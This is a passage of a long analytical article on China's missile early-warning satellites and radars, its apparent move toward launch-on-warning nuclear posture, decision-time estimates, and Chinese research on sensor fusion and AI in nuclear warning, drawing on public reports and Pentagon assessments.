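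The paraphrase doesn't identify the two satellites, but orbits recorded by Orbital Focus, a satellite-tracking website, suggest that TJS-12 and TJS-14 are the most likely candidates. TJS-2, TJS-5, TJS-6 and TJS-7 all reached their positions on orbits tilted almost exactly one degree to the equator, while the three suspected eavesdropping satellites arrived with a tilt of less than 0.2 degrees. TJS-12 and TJS-14, launched five weeks apart, both arrived with a tilt of about two degrees. TJS-12 also took the position that TJS-7 had left in 2022, although some lists class TJS-12 as an eavesdropping satellite.

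| Satellite | Launch | Last position listed by Orbital Focus | Area below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TJS-2 | 5 January 2017 | 66.5° E | Indian Ocean |
| TJS-5 | 7 January 2020 | 107.5° E | western Indonesia |
| TJS-6 | 4 February 2021 | 178.6° E | central Pacific |
| TJS-7 | 24 August 2021 | 99.5° W | Pacific, south of Mexico |
| TJS-12 | 20 December 2024 | 146.5° E | western Pacific |
| TJS-14 | 23 January 2025 | 18.3° E | central Africa |

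TJS-7's position is the best evidence of its purpose. In November 2022 China moved it more than 110 degrees east, to almost the same longitude as the American missile silos in North Dakota. James Acton argued a few months later that it would detect launches from the American silos, while TJS-5 and TJS-6 covered the Pacific. From TJS-6, the silos in Montana are at the edge of the visible Earth and those in North Dakota are just beyond it. China therefore probably had no good view of the American missile fields from geosynchronous orbit before the move. An eavesdropping satellite would also be useful there, so the position is strong evidence, but not proof, that TJS-7 is a warning satellite.

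It also means that the Earth blocks the direct line from TJS-7 to Chinese territory. The satellite's data must go through another satellite or a ground station abroad, which adds a link that could fail.

China launched nine TJS satellites in 2025 and sent three more towards geosynchronous orbit within about a month in mid-2026, according to China in Space's *TJSW-26A Sent Towards Geostationary Space From Wenchang*. Ukraine's National Space Facilities Control and Test Center (2026) recorded another pair, TJS-27A and B, on 30 July. Nobody outside China seems to know what these satellites are for, and since the TJS name covers several programmes, the number of launches is weak evidence of how many warning satellites China has.

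It is also unclear how many of the older satellites work. The catalogue entry *Spacecraft information* lists TJS-2 as operational, with orbital data from June 2026. But as with Russia's Tundras, the orbital data don't show whether the sensor works, because a satellite with a dead sensor could still hold its position.

### Detecting a missile by its heat

The wavelength at which a hot object glows most brightly, in micrometres, is roughly

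λ = 2,898 ÷ T,

where T is its temperature in kelvin. Rocket exhaust at 1,500 K is brightest at about 1.9 micrometres, while the ground, at 290 K, is brightest at about 10. A sensor tuned to two or three micrometres therefore picks up the exhaust and very little of the ground's own heat. Water vapour low in the atmosphere absorbs some of these wavelengths. That darkens the background further, but it also hides the missile until it has climbed above the thickest air.

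Sunlight contains the same infrared wavelengths as missile exhaust. High clouds can reflect it to a satellite from above most of the water vapour that would otherwise absorb it, which is how the Soviet Oko satellites falsely reported missiles in 1983. Wildfires, volcanoes and burning gas wells are also hot enough to be detected. Software can reject most of these because they stay in place, while a missile accelerates. A satellite launch is harder to reject because it also uses a large rocket, and only the rocket's later course shows that it isn't an attack.

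A single satellite also measures only the direction of the heat, not its distance. Two satellites viewing the same launch from different places can fix its position, but with only one, the software has to estimate the missile's path by comparing the launch with known types of missile. An American missile aimed at North Korea or parts of eastern Russia would set off in much the same direction as one aimed at Beijing. If TJS-7 is the only satellite with a good view of the silos, China might therefore know at first that the United States had launched a missile but not which country it was aimed at.

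In 2019, Li Wenjie and colleagues, several of them at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, published an analysis of sources in space that cause false alarms in infrared warning satellites, followed in 2020 by a review of ways to suppress false alarms. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite both papers as evidence that Chinese specialists take the risk seriously but look mainly for technical fixes.

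### Ninety seconds, then three to four minutes

The Pentagon says the TJS satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental ballistic missile within 90 seconds of launch, with "an early warning alert sent to a command center ...". These were the first such details the Pentagon had published about China's warning system, according to *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026).

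"Reportedly" suggests that the Pentagon was repeating a claim from another source, which the sentence doesn't name. The claim could have come from a Chinese journal, a foreign government or American intelligence. The Heritage Foundation and *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) repeat the figures, but both took them from the Pentagon, so they don't independently confirm them.

The wording also doesn't make clear whether the three to four minutes run from launch or from detection. If they run from launch, the alert reaches the command centre within four minutes of launch, but if they run from detection, it could take up to five and a half. It is also unclear whether the figures describe a test, a design requirement or normal performance, and whether they would apply to 200 missiles as well as to one.

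Ninety seconds is at least believable. A missile that gains 20 metres per second of speed every second climbs 10 km, above most cloud, in

√(2 × 10,000 ÷ 20) ≈ 32 seconds.

If a sensor scanned each spot every ten seconds and the software required four detections, the system would report the launch after 62 to 72 seconds. China's actual scanning rate isn't public, but these assumptions are modest, and American satellites have long worked at about this speed.

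On the more favourable reading, China's leaders would have at least 26 minutes between the alert and the arrival of a missile with a 30-minute flight time. They would have much less if they waited for a radar to confirm the alert.

### The radars

The Pentagon says China has several large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning an antenna. One stands on a mountain in Yiyuan county, in the eastern province of Shandong, about 110 km south-east of Jinan. A commercial satellite image from February 2022 showed a new array there, built since November 2019. It faces north-east and probably covers North and South Korea, most of Japan and part of Russia's Far East, according to Defense News' *New Chinese radar looks towards Japan, satellite image shows* (2022). An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the radar monitored missile threats from the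 Koreas and Japan and had been in use for some time.

Another radar is in Heilongjiang, China's north-easternmost province. The Shanghai news site Guancha published photographs of it in August 2015, and Army Recognition's *New long-range early-warning radar system revealed in China* (2015) compared its appearance to that of PAVE PAWS, an American warning radar. Such photographs are good evidence of where a radar is and which way it faces, but they can't show its range or whether its data reach the same command centre as the satellites' data.

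The radar in Heilongjiang is the most important one for detecting American land-based missiles. A missile fired from North Dakota at Beijing would fly about 9,500 km and arrive from the north-north-east, over Siberia. The radar is roughly as far from Beijing as Olenegorsk is from Moscow, so the earlier Russian example should roughly apply. If the radar faces the right way, it would detect the warhead about 15 minutes before impact. Leaders who waited for radar confirmation would lose about 11 of their 26 minutes.

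The radars would provide a measurement that depends on different physics from the satellites'. Sunlight on a cloud can't produce a radar echo, and radar data can be used to calculate where the warhead will land. The Pentagon thinks that the radars "probably can corroborate incoming missile alerts" from the satellites early enough for China to launch a counterstrike before impact. Korda infers that, if this is accurate, China is developing a two-sensor system much like the American and Russian ones.

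### Attacks from several directions

The American missile silos in North Dakota, Montana and Wyoming are easier for China to watch than American submarines, because the silos don't move. The submarines could fire from much of the Pacific and from other oceans.

A geosynchronous satellite can view the Earth out to about 81 degrees from the point directly below it. The widest gap between the six satellites in the table, from TJS-7 across the Atlantic to TJS-14, is 118 degrees of longitude. If all six carry working infrared sensors, at least one can therefore view every point on the equator, and most of the oceans to the north and south are also covered. Many places would be in view of only one satellite, though, and if TJS-7 failed, China would lose its good view of the American silos.

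Coverage is worst in the far north, where geosynchronous satellites view the surface at a steep slant and can't see it at all near the pole. China has probably been working to close this gap too. It launched two experimental satellites called Shiyan-10 in 2021 and 2022, TJS-13 in December 2024 and TJS-21 in November 2025, all towards elongated orbits, according to ISS Tracker's *China launches TJS-21 towards Molniya orbit*. TJS-13's orbit ranges from about 1,700 to 38,700 km in altitude and is tilted 63 degrees, much like those of Russia's Tundra satellites. Three satellites in such orbits can continuously cover high latitudes, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not There"… Suspicious Orbit Change of Chinese Spy Satellite*.

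But communications and eavesdropping satellites also use these orbits, and SpaceNews reported that the purpose of Shiyan-10 was unknown. China has ten warning satellites if all four watch for missiles and all six geosynchronous satellites work, but the total could also be five. Russia planned ten and has fewer than five working.

For submarine launches, the radars' direction matters more than their range. A missile fired from 3,000 km away might arrive in about 14 minutes, leaving ten minutes after a satellite alert at minute four. A radar near the target and facing the missile would detect it at about the time the alert arrived, because the missile would soon rise above the horizon, so confirmation would add almost no delay. But a radar with a single face typically covers about 120 degrees, and a missile from the Philippine Sea, to the south-east, would approach outside the view of the north-east-facing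 array at Yiyuan. China would need another radar for that direction, and ideally radars with overlapping coverage, so that a single fault couldn't leave a satellite report unconfirmed.

Stealth bombers and cruise missiles are also hard for China's warning satellites to detect, because they give off little heat. Richter and Tom think the Chinese military wants to detect them mainly to shoot them down, not as a basis for launching nuclear weapons. A Chinese analyst they cite acknowledged in 2024 that people can't keep up with the growing number of satellite images in which stealth aircraft might appear.

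### Machine processing does not need AI

An alert within four minutes implies that computers do most of the processing. From a geosynchronous satellite, the Earth appears as a disc of about 127 million square kilometres. If the satellite took one measurement per square kilometre every ten seconds, the software would have to check almost 13 million measurements a second. Software can do this with fixed rules. The United States and the Soviet Union built infrared warning satellites in the 1970s, long before modern machine learning, so the Pentagon's figures are not evidence that China's system uses AI.

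The detection and alert times also don't show whether a person must approve the alert. If both are measured from launch, 90 to 150 seconds pass between detection and alert, enough for an officer to review the report and release it. China may require this step, or its software may send the alert without anyone's approval, as Ryabikhin says Russia's does.

Some of the published Chinese work on false alarms is also conventional. In 2021 Liu Hongliang and two colleagues proposed combining several scans within a "prediction gate". The software uses an object's track to predict where it should appear next, and counts a new signal only if it falls in that area. Say random noise triggers one patch of sky in 1,000 and each gate contains ten patches. The chance that noise at a given patch starts a false track and continues it through two more scans is then about

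0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. Nothing in this requires the software to learn from data.

Three other papers are closer to AI. In 2017 Li Changxi and colleagues described a neural network that combines measurements of a ballistic missile from several sensors over time into one identification. Lin Han, Li and another co-author published a related method in 2018. In 2021 Xue Guibin and three colleagues designed a system meant to make missile recognition faster and more automatic by combining data from many sensors. Richter and Tom link the four researchers to the military's missile test complex at Korla, in the western region of Xinjiang.

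Their survey describes the aims of these methods but gives no test data or error rates. Performance would depend heavily on the training data. Engineers at a test range may have recordings of real missile flights, which most researchers lack, but these would mainly be of Chinese missiles, and a network trained on them might do worse with American ones. Engineers could simulate flights of any missile, but the accuracy of the simulation would depend on how well they understood that missile.

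It is also uncertain whether the research was intended for nuclear warning. "Target recognition" in missile research often means telling a warhead from decoys and debris, which matters most to a defender trying to intercept it. The same software could serve both interception and warning, but an error that wastes an interceptor is much less serious than one that contributes to a false warning of nuclear attack.

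### One verdict or two

Richter and Tom conclude from this research that China's warning system probably lacks dual phenomenology, a rule that a warning from one type of sensor must wait for confirmation from another. Korda's reading of the Pentagon report suggests that China has such a rule or is moving towards one. All three agree that China has the necessary satellites and radars.

Data fusion, the merging of readings from several sensors into a single assessment, can weaken such a rule even while it makes the system more accurate on average. Take the figures used earlier, with satellites and radars that each detect 99 per cent of attacks and have a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a false one. The satellites report an attack, but the radar, with a clear view of where the missiles should be, detects nothing. Under dual phenomenology there is no confirmed attack. A fusion program would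 instead multiply the two pieces of evidence:

(0.99 ÷ 0.0001) × (0.01 ÷ 0.9999) ≈ 99.

The readings are 99 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. If the developers trained the program on equal numbers of attacks and false alarms, they would in effect build in the assumption that the two are equally common, and the program would report a 99 per cent chance of attack. With a prior chance of one in a million, as in the Petrov example, the result would be about one in 10,000. An officer shown only the 99 per cent figure could not tell that the radar readings conflicted with it.

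Engineers can avoid this design problem by displaying each sensor's result beside the combined one. Richter and Tom list separate assessments for each type of sensor among the signs that would change their minds, along with evidence that fused results are only advisory. They found few such signs in Chinese journals. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main concern was false negatives. A military with that priority would find fusion more attractive than a two-sensor rule.

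Richter and Tom's argument is reasonable about research priorities but weaker about procedure. A rule about when officers may report an attack to China's leaders would probably be secret, and engineers have little reason to discuss it in a paper on neural networks. Richter and Tom accept that nobody can judge the matter with high confidence. Their "likely" seems slightly too strong to me for the system in service, though the danger they identify is real.

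### Prototypes and working systems

The most impressive figures tend to come from prototypes. In 2024 a team led by Zheng Xiaoping of Tsinghua University said it had built a radar that could track ten missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound and identify false targets. In ground-based simulations, its distance error was 28 cm, according to *China’s new interception radar ‘can track 10 hypersonic missiles at Mach 20’* (South China Morning Post, 2024). Its range is a little over 600 km, which a missile at that speed covers in about 90 seconds. The radar could help aim an interceptor, but it would detect missiles far too late for early warning.

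No public source shows machine learning in use in China's warning satellites, its large radars or the command centre that receives their data. But in May 2024 the company VSAT Technology launched a civilian infrared weather satellite that processes data on board with AI, according to China Daily's *Shengzhou enterprise launches China's first commercial infrared meteorological satellite* (2024). It is designed to find wildfires, one of the heat sources that a missile warning satellite has to filter out.

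## China's move toward launch on warning

China's new satellites and radars could let its leaders launch before an attack lands, but only if some missiles can be launched within minutes. For most of its nuclear history, China had neither the sensors nor the missiles for this. It now has some of both, and the Pentagon believes it is combining them into what Chinese texts call early-warning counterstrike. How far China has got depends largely on whether the missiles in its new silos have warheads on them, which satellite pictures don't show.

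### A force built to wait

Mao Zedong believed that a few nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. After its first test in 1964, China therefore built a small, secretive force, aimed it at cities and kept it at low readiness, according to Ellis (2025) in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*. It stored warheads apart from missiles, which would have delayed retaliation by hours or possibly days, according to Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) points out that the delay mattered little because China planned to respond only after an enemy strike.

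In the 1970s and 1980s, Chinese planners considered launching earlier, but the warning systems they needed proved unreliable, according to *The Pentagon's 2021 China Military Power Report* (Erickson 2021). They may also have felt less need to launch early by then. Hui Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that in the 1980s Chinese leaders judged their force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and then stopped expanding it. As late as 2019, China had about 290 warheads, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States.

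### What Chinese military texts say

The clearest Chinese description of early-warning counterstrike is in the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' main research institute. The passage, quoted in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025), permits China to launch a rapid nuclear counterattack, when conditions allow and when necessary, after "truly ascertaining that the enemy has already launched nuclear missiles against us" and before the enemy's warheads explode.

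The passage describes an option rather than a standing order. Like Russia's Basic Principles, it requires a high degree of certainty but doesn't define it, so it is unclear whether a satellite report would be enough to meet the requirement.

A 2015 government white paper listed better strategic early warning among the aims for China's nuclear forces. From 2016 to 2020, engineers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering published several papers on how to measure the performance of an early-warning counterstrike system. (The Rocket Force operates China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles.) One of the papers, from 2019, called early-warning counterstrike an important form of combat "in development", which suggests the system was still unfinished. The engineers thought it would spare China the "passive situation" of responding only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory.

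The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* no longer mentions early-warning counterstrike, but it calls for missiles to be on fairly high alert in peacetime. Cheng infers that China wants the readiness without committing itself to launching before impact. The omission may simply reflect that a different institution wrote the 2020 edition. Cheng attributes both editions to the Academy of Military Science, but Richter and Tom cite the 2020 one as a National Defense University book. If Richter and Tom are right, the omission is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

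None of these texts proves what Xi Jinping, China's leader, has decided. Cheng cites the analyst Gregory Kulacki, who warns that military textbooks neither dictate nor directly reflect the leadership's views. But China restricts public discussion of nuclear policy, so the publication of several papers on launch on warning suggests that the leadership at least tolerates the idea.

### The Pentagon's changing judgments

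The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress are the main public source for the claim that China is putting the idea into practice.

| Date | Judgment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Chinese military writings show interest in launch on warning, but it is an aspiration |
| November 2021 | China is pursuing a launch-on-warning posture |
| 2023 | China is implementing early-warning counterstrike |
| October 2024 (Defense Intelligence Agency) | China is integrating its newer silos into the posture |
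| December 2024 | China is pursuing early-warning counterstrike and keeps part of the Rocket Force at heightened readiness |
| December 2025 | China "probably made progress on its attempts to achieve" the capability |

Gorgoń describes the 2019 and 2023 judgments, Erickson describes the 2021 judgment, and Cheng describes those from 2024. The 2025 wording is from California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, which quotes the sentence in full. In it, the Pentagon calls the capability "similar to" launch on warning and predicts that China will keep refining the capability and training on it for the rest of the decade.

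The evidence in the reports became more detailed over these years, but the Pentagon's confidence did not rise steadily. The 2025 edition is the first to give detection times, yet its wording, "probably made progress on its attempts", is weaker than "implementing". The difference may only reflect new drafters or a new administration. It could also reflect the distinction between capability and posture, since China could have most of the equipment and crew capability for launch on warning without operating that way every day.

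*Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025), a study for a US defence agency, found that China had all three elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: sensors that can track an attack, some forces that can launch at short notice, and a command system that can process a warning and send an order in time. But China did not yet appear to have changed its posture. A month later, Cheng wrote that China was "likely adopting" launch on warning.

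Some American officers were less careful in describing China's posture. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in April 2021 that China was putting some of its intercontinental missiles on a launch-on-warning posture. The Pentagon's report seven months later said only that China was pursuing such a posture.

### Silos, loaded missiles and the December 2024 launches

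China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles since 2020, by Zhang's count. They are in three desert fields in the north and west, near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. Researchers found the fields on commercial satellite images in 2021, so their existence is the best-established fact in this debate.

According to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US 'increasingly vulnerable'*, the Pentagon's 2025 report adds that China has "likely loaded" more than 100 of the silos with DF-31-class missiles, and that these missiles are "very likely intended to support" early-warning counterstrike. The Pentagon is more confident about the missiles' purpose than about whether they are in the silos. It has not published the evidence for either judgment.

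Silos make sense for launch on warning because their missiles can be ready at all times, and solid fuel removes the need to fill a tank before launch. But silos don't move, and the United States knows where they are. Suppose it fired two warheads at each of the 320, and each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. The number of silos left would be

320 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 3.

A more detailed model in CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* produced a similar result. It found that if China filled every silo with an armed missile and waited out a first strike, no more than two or three missiles would be expected to survive. CSIS concludes that without a mature system for launching under attack, the silos would add little to China's ability to retaliate.

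Empty silos could also increase the number of warheads needed for an attack. If only 100 silos held missiles, the United States would need 200 warheads, at two per silo, if it knew which ones were loaded, and 640 if it didn't, about a sixth of its stockpile. This may be part of the reason China built so many, but on average only one of the 100 missiles would survive such an attack. China would have to launch the others before impact or lose them.

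In December 2024 the Rocket Force launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China. Kakutani and Zhang (2026) write in *China* that the Pentagon took this as a sign that the force could rapidly launch multiple silo-based missiles, as early-warning counterstrike requires.

The launches are good evidence that crews were practising rapid firing. They are weaker evidence of launch on warning, because a country retaliating after an attack would also want to fire its surviving missiles quickly, either to launch them before a second wave arrived or to overwhelm missile defences. After a series of corruption cases, the Rocket Force may also have wanted to check that its missiles worked. A warning from a satellite or radar at the start of the exercise would settle the question, but the Pentagon's published account doesn't mention one. It also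 doesn't give the number of missiles or the interval between launches.

The evidence from a flight test three months earlier is even more ambiguous. On 25 September 2024 the Rocket Force fired a missile from Hainan island about 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean since 1980. Decker Eveleth, an American analyst, suggested that the test might have simulated an early-warning counterstrike. According to Erickson, the Pentagon thought it was probably practice for firing into empty ocean as a warning during a crisis.

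Reports of smaller exercises are more specific about timing. Gorgoń describes one in which a brigade learned of an incoming strike just as it finished its preparations. It fired its missile and moved its equipment away a minute before the enemy warheads were due, but it did not have to prepare after the warning came. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force strategist, has claimed that reaction times fell "from days and hours to minutes".

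### How many minutes are left

The Pentagon's figures for detection and alert allow an estimate of how long China's leaders would have to decide. The table uses the reading of those figures that leaves them more time, in which the alert reaches a command centre four minutes after the enemy launch. The times for sending the order and launching the missiles are assumptions, since China has published neither.

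| Step | 30-minute flight | 12-minute flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.5 min | 1.5 min | Pentagon |
| Alert reaches command centre | 2.5 min | 2.5 min | Pentagon |
| Sending the order | 3 min | 3 min | Assumption |
| Launching and getting clear of the silo | 4 min | 4 min | Assumption |
| Left for a decision | 19 min | 1 min | Remainder |

If officers took four minutes to assess the alert and another five to reach and brief the leaders, the leaders would have ten of the 19 minutes left. If they also insisted on radar confirmation, which would come around minute 15 for a missile from North Dakota, they would have eight minutes after that.

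Tong Zhao's *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (2015), republished by the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar estimate before most of the equipment existed. It gave Chinese leaders about 15 minutes at most and argued that no leader should want to be in that position. Cheng quotes a much lower estimate from Hans Kristensen, who expected "a couple of minutes of deliberation". The two estimates are easier to reconcile if Kristensen was allowing for more checks or a shorter missile flight.

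A 12-minute flight would leave leaders almost no time to decide. On the less favourable reading of the Pentagon's figures, the alert would arrive at five and a half minutes, 30 seconds too late for them to act. Even if sending the order took one minute and launching took two, they would have only five minutes in all.

A submarine's missiles would reach some targets sooner than others. A submarine about 750 km east of southern Taiwan would be roughly 2,300 km from Beijing, a distance consistent with a flight of about 12 minutes. The silos near Yumen would be about 3,600 km away, so a missile fired at them might take 16 minutes. The longer flight would give the leaders five minutes to save the silo missiles, but the warheads aimed at Beijing could kill the leaders about four minutes before those missiles had to be out of their silos.

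Finding the leaders who must approve a launch could take up much of this time. *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (Cunningham, 2023) states that members of both the Politburo Standing Committee (the Communist Party's top leadership group) and the Central Military Commission (which commands the armed forces) must agree before China puts nuclear weapons on alert or launches them. If they had secure telephones with them, they could probably hold a conference call in 19 minutes, but not in one minute.

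Faster equipment would help most with the longer flight. Automated order transmission could save perhaps two of the three minutes in the table, and software that sorted the sensor data could shorten the officers' assessment. Neither would make much difference to the 12-minute attack. To launch before impact in that case, the leaders would need to have delegated the decision in advance to other people or a machine. That seems unlikely, because Xi has publicly endorsed human control of nuclear use, and Cheng thinks Xi would hesitate to delegate the decision even to his own officers. China could instead accept losing the silos in a surprise attack from nearby and rely on its mobile missiles and submarines.

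### Does it break the no-first-use pledge?

China's no-first-use pledge leaves it free to respond to a nuclear attack, so whether launch on warning is consistent with the pledge depends partly on when an attack counts as having begun.

The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* treats the enemy's launch as the start of the attack, so a Chinese launch before the first explosion would still be a response. The Rocket Force engineers also described their system as a reply to an enemy first strike. In 2019, however, Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, said that launch on warning would violate no first use and called on all nuclear states to abandon it.

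Fu was speaking for the government, so his statement has more formal authority than a textbook. But he was also a diplomat criticising something the United States and Russia did, at a time when China could barely have done it itself. The silos are more consistent with the textbook than with his statement.

The textbook's reading holds only if the enemy really has launched nuclear missiles. Suppose China's system produced a serious false alarm once in ten years, and its leaders had a one in 100 chance of believing it. The risk of a mistaken launch would be one in 1,000 each year and, over 50 years,

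1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, made the general point in 2024, when he argued that raising the readiness of nuclear forces makes false alarms more likely, according to Richter and Tom.

A correct warning could also lead China to use nuclear weapons first if it mistook a conventional missile for a nuclear one. The danger is small for American land-based intercontinental missiles, because all of them are nuclear. It is greater for shorter-range missiles in a war over Taiwan, in which both sides would probably fire many conventional weapons.

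Richard raised a different objection, telling Congress that putting missiles on a launch-on-warning posture called the pledge itself into question because it suggested that China was preparing to strike first. Ready missiles could be used to strike first, but a country would also need them to respond quickly. When another American official said that China's new silos gave it a first-strike capability, Kristensen replied that one could say the same of any nuclear state.

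Cheng looked for signs that China was abandoning its no-first-use pledge. She found more warheads on missiles and more high-alert drills, but no exercises that practised first use. Chinese missile drills assume that an enemy has already struck, and some simulate radioactive contamination. A 2013 white paper alarmed foreign analysts by leaving out the pledge, but later white papers restored it. A minority in China argues for dropping it. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired general who wants to keep the pledge, says its opponents believe it would leave China "in a very passive position" in a war over Taiwan. A 2004 military manual suggests threatening to use nuclear weapons if conventional attacks endangered the regime or the country's nuclear facilities.

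That evidence supports Cheng's conclusion that the pledge still guides Chinese planning, but it can't show what China's leaders would do if they believed they were about to lose power.

### An old strategy or a new one

Zhang's article, published in December 2026, is the strongest recent argument that China's aims have not changed. He draws on many Chinese-language sources to argue that China has always sized its force against its main adversary, which in the 1980s was the Soviet Union. After 2011 China's leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. Their main fear was that American weapons could destroy most of China's missiles on the ground and that missile defences could stop the rest. On this view, launch on warning is a new way to pursue China's long-standing aim of being able to strike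 back.

A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers feared American AI could help find and destroy China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Better tracking would threaten China's mobile launchers most, since they depend on hiding.

The Chinese government's account is similar, though it does not admit to a buildup. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China repeated its no-first-use pledge and promised to keep its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". It accused the United States of strengthening its ability to fight a nuclear war and listed what China was improving in response, including strategic early warning, command and control, "rapid response" and the survival of its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association. That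 list comes close to describing launch on warning, but the paper does not state that China would launch before impact.

On 16 June 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, dismissed foreign reports of an expanding arsenal as "unfounded speculations and propaganda". China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026) quotes him as saying that China never engages in a nuclear arms race. The word "unfounded" is hard to reconcile with 320 new silos and an arsenal that has more than doubled since 2019. In the published remarks, Chen neither confirmed nor denied that China was moving to launch on warning.

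Tong Zhao is more doubtful that China's aims have stayed the same. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he wrote that China's nuclear expansion and its interest in launching under attack raised urgent questions about whether it was still committed to its traditionally limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States. According to Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*, he argued in 2026 that Chinese leaders had expanded the force largely because they believed that apparent weakness invited American pressure, and that they hoped to undermine America's "confidence in its overall dominance". Zhao has also written that many senior Chinese officials and experts don't know the government's nuclear strategy. If so, even the Chinese sources that Zhang uses may not reveal it.

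If Zhang is right, the size of China's force will depend heavily on which missile defences and other weapons the United States builds, and American restraint could limit it. If China instead mainly wants to look strong, its leaders have no obvious point at which to stop building.

Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, in a 2023 article that Cheng cites, explain the change as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. They call it "entangled" because nuclear and conventional forces are mixed. Conventional American missiles could destroy Chinese nuclear launchers, for example, and some Chinese missiles can carry either kind of warhead. The change in posture can therefore be real and far-reaching even if neither government meant to become more aggressive. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, accepts that some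 of the rivalry works this way, but thinks scholars have paid too little attention to why the two governments misread each other.

Zhang's explanation seems sufficient for launch on warning. A country that feared losing nearly all its silo missiles would want to be able to launch them early, whatever its other aims. His argument explains less well China's probable work on low-yield warheads for shorter-range missiles and bombers, which Erickson reports from the Pentagon's 2025 findings. Such weapons would do little to protect the force from a first strike and would be more useful for deterring or fighting a limited nuclear war in the region.

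### Warheads, training and purges

Launch on warning requires missiles that already carry warheads. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 24 Chinese warheads were on missiles. The current estimate, by some of the same researchers, is 34. One of China's six Type 094 missile submarines is always deployed, according to CSIS, and each can carry up to 12 missiles. If the deployed submarine carried 12 missiles with one warhead each, 22 warheads would be left for all land-based missiles, so at least 78 of 100 loaded silos would contain missiles that couldn't be used within half an hour.

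The Pentagon's view that the loaded silos are meant for early-warning counterstrike is hard to reconcile with that figure, unless China plans to fit the other warheads in a crisis. The estimate of 34 could also be too low, since nobody outside China can see warheads being fitted inside closed silos. The number of armed missiles matters more than the number of silos. China could launch a small counterstrike on warning with 22 armed missiles on land, but having 100 or more would bring its posture much closer to Russia's.

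If China fitted warheads to its missiles only in a crisis, a false alarm in peacetime would be less dangerous. But China would then be raising its readiness just when the two sides were most afraid of each other, and the United States might mistake the work for preparations to strike first.

More reliable submarines would make launch on warning less necessary. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* reports that on 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile, probably a JL-2, more than 7,200 km into the Pacific, the first test at the missile's full range (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon thinks China's submarines now carry the longer-range JL-3. But CSIS doubts the submarines would survive an American attack, and Zhang also counts them among the buildup's weak points.

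China's training is hard to judge from outside. The December 2024 launches tested the last step, and the brigade exercise tested a unit's reaction to a warning. No public account describes an exercise that ran from a satellite alert through a decision by senior leaders to a launch from the new silos. China may well have held one in secret. The Pentagon expects years of further training.

Xi has removed many of the people who would run such a system. In 2023 he replaced the Rocket Force's commander and its political commissar, the Communist Party's senior representative in the service, with officers from the navy and air force. The new commander later lost his post too. Investigators have removed deputy commanders, chiefs of staff and engineers who worked on nuclear weapons. Erickson reports the Pentagon's view that this "may be raising questions among leadership about force readiness" but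 could improve the force in the long run. The Central Military Commission lost its defence minister in 2023, and two more members were under investigation or presumed suspended by early 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025).

The purges don't seem to have stopped the buildup. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) found that the Chinese military advanced significantly over the same period and added nuclear warheads. The Pentagon says warhead production slowed in 2024, but it still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

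Xi's distrust of his officers gives him a reason to keep warheads away from missiles, because an officer who has only one can't launch a nuclear weapon without permission. Launch on warning requires him to give up that safeguard for at least part of the force. The Rocket Force appears to be giving up other safeguards too. Richter and Tom report that in November 2025 a National Defense University publication praised the head of an office at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

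## Chinese statements and writing on AI in nuclear forces

If China launches on warning, its leaders will have only minutes to decide, and they may want to automate more of the process. The clearest limit China has publicly accepted is that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese and American governments announced this after Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months.

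### The Lima statement, word by word

Each government published an account of the meeting. The table compares the passages on AI in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and in the Chinese foreign ministry's English version, taken from Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*.

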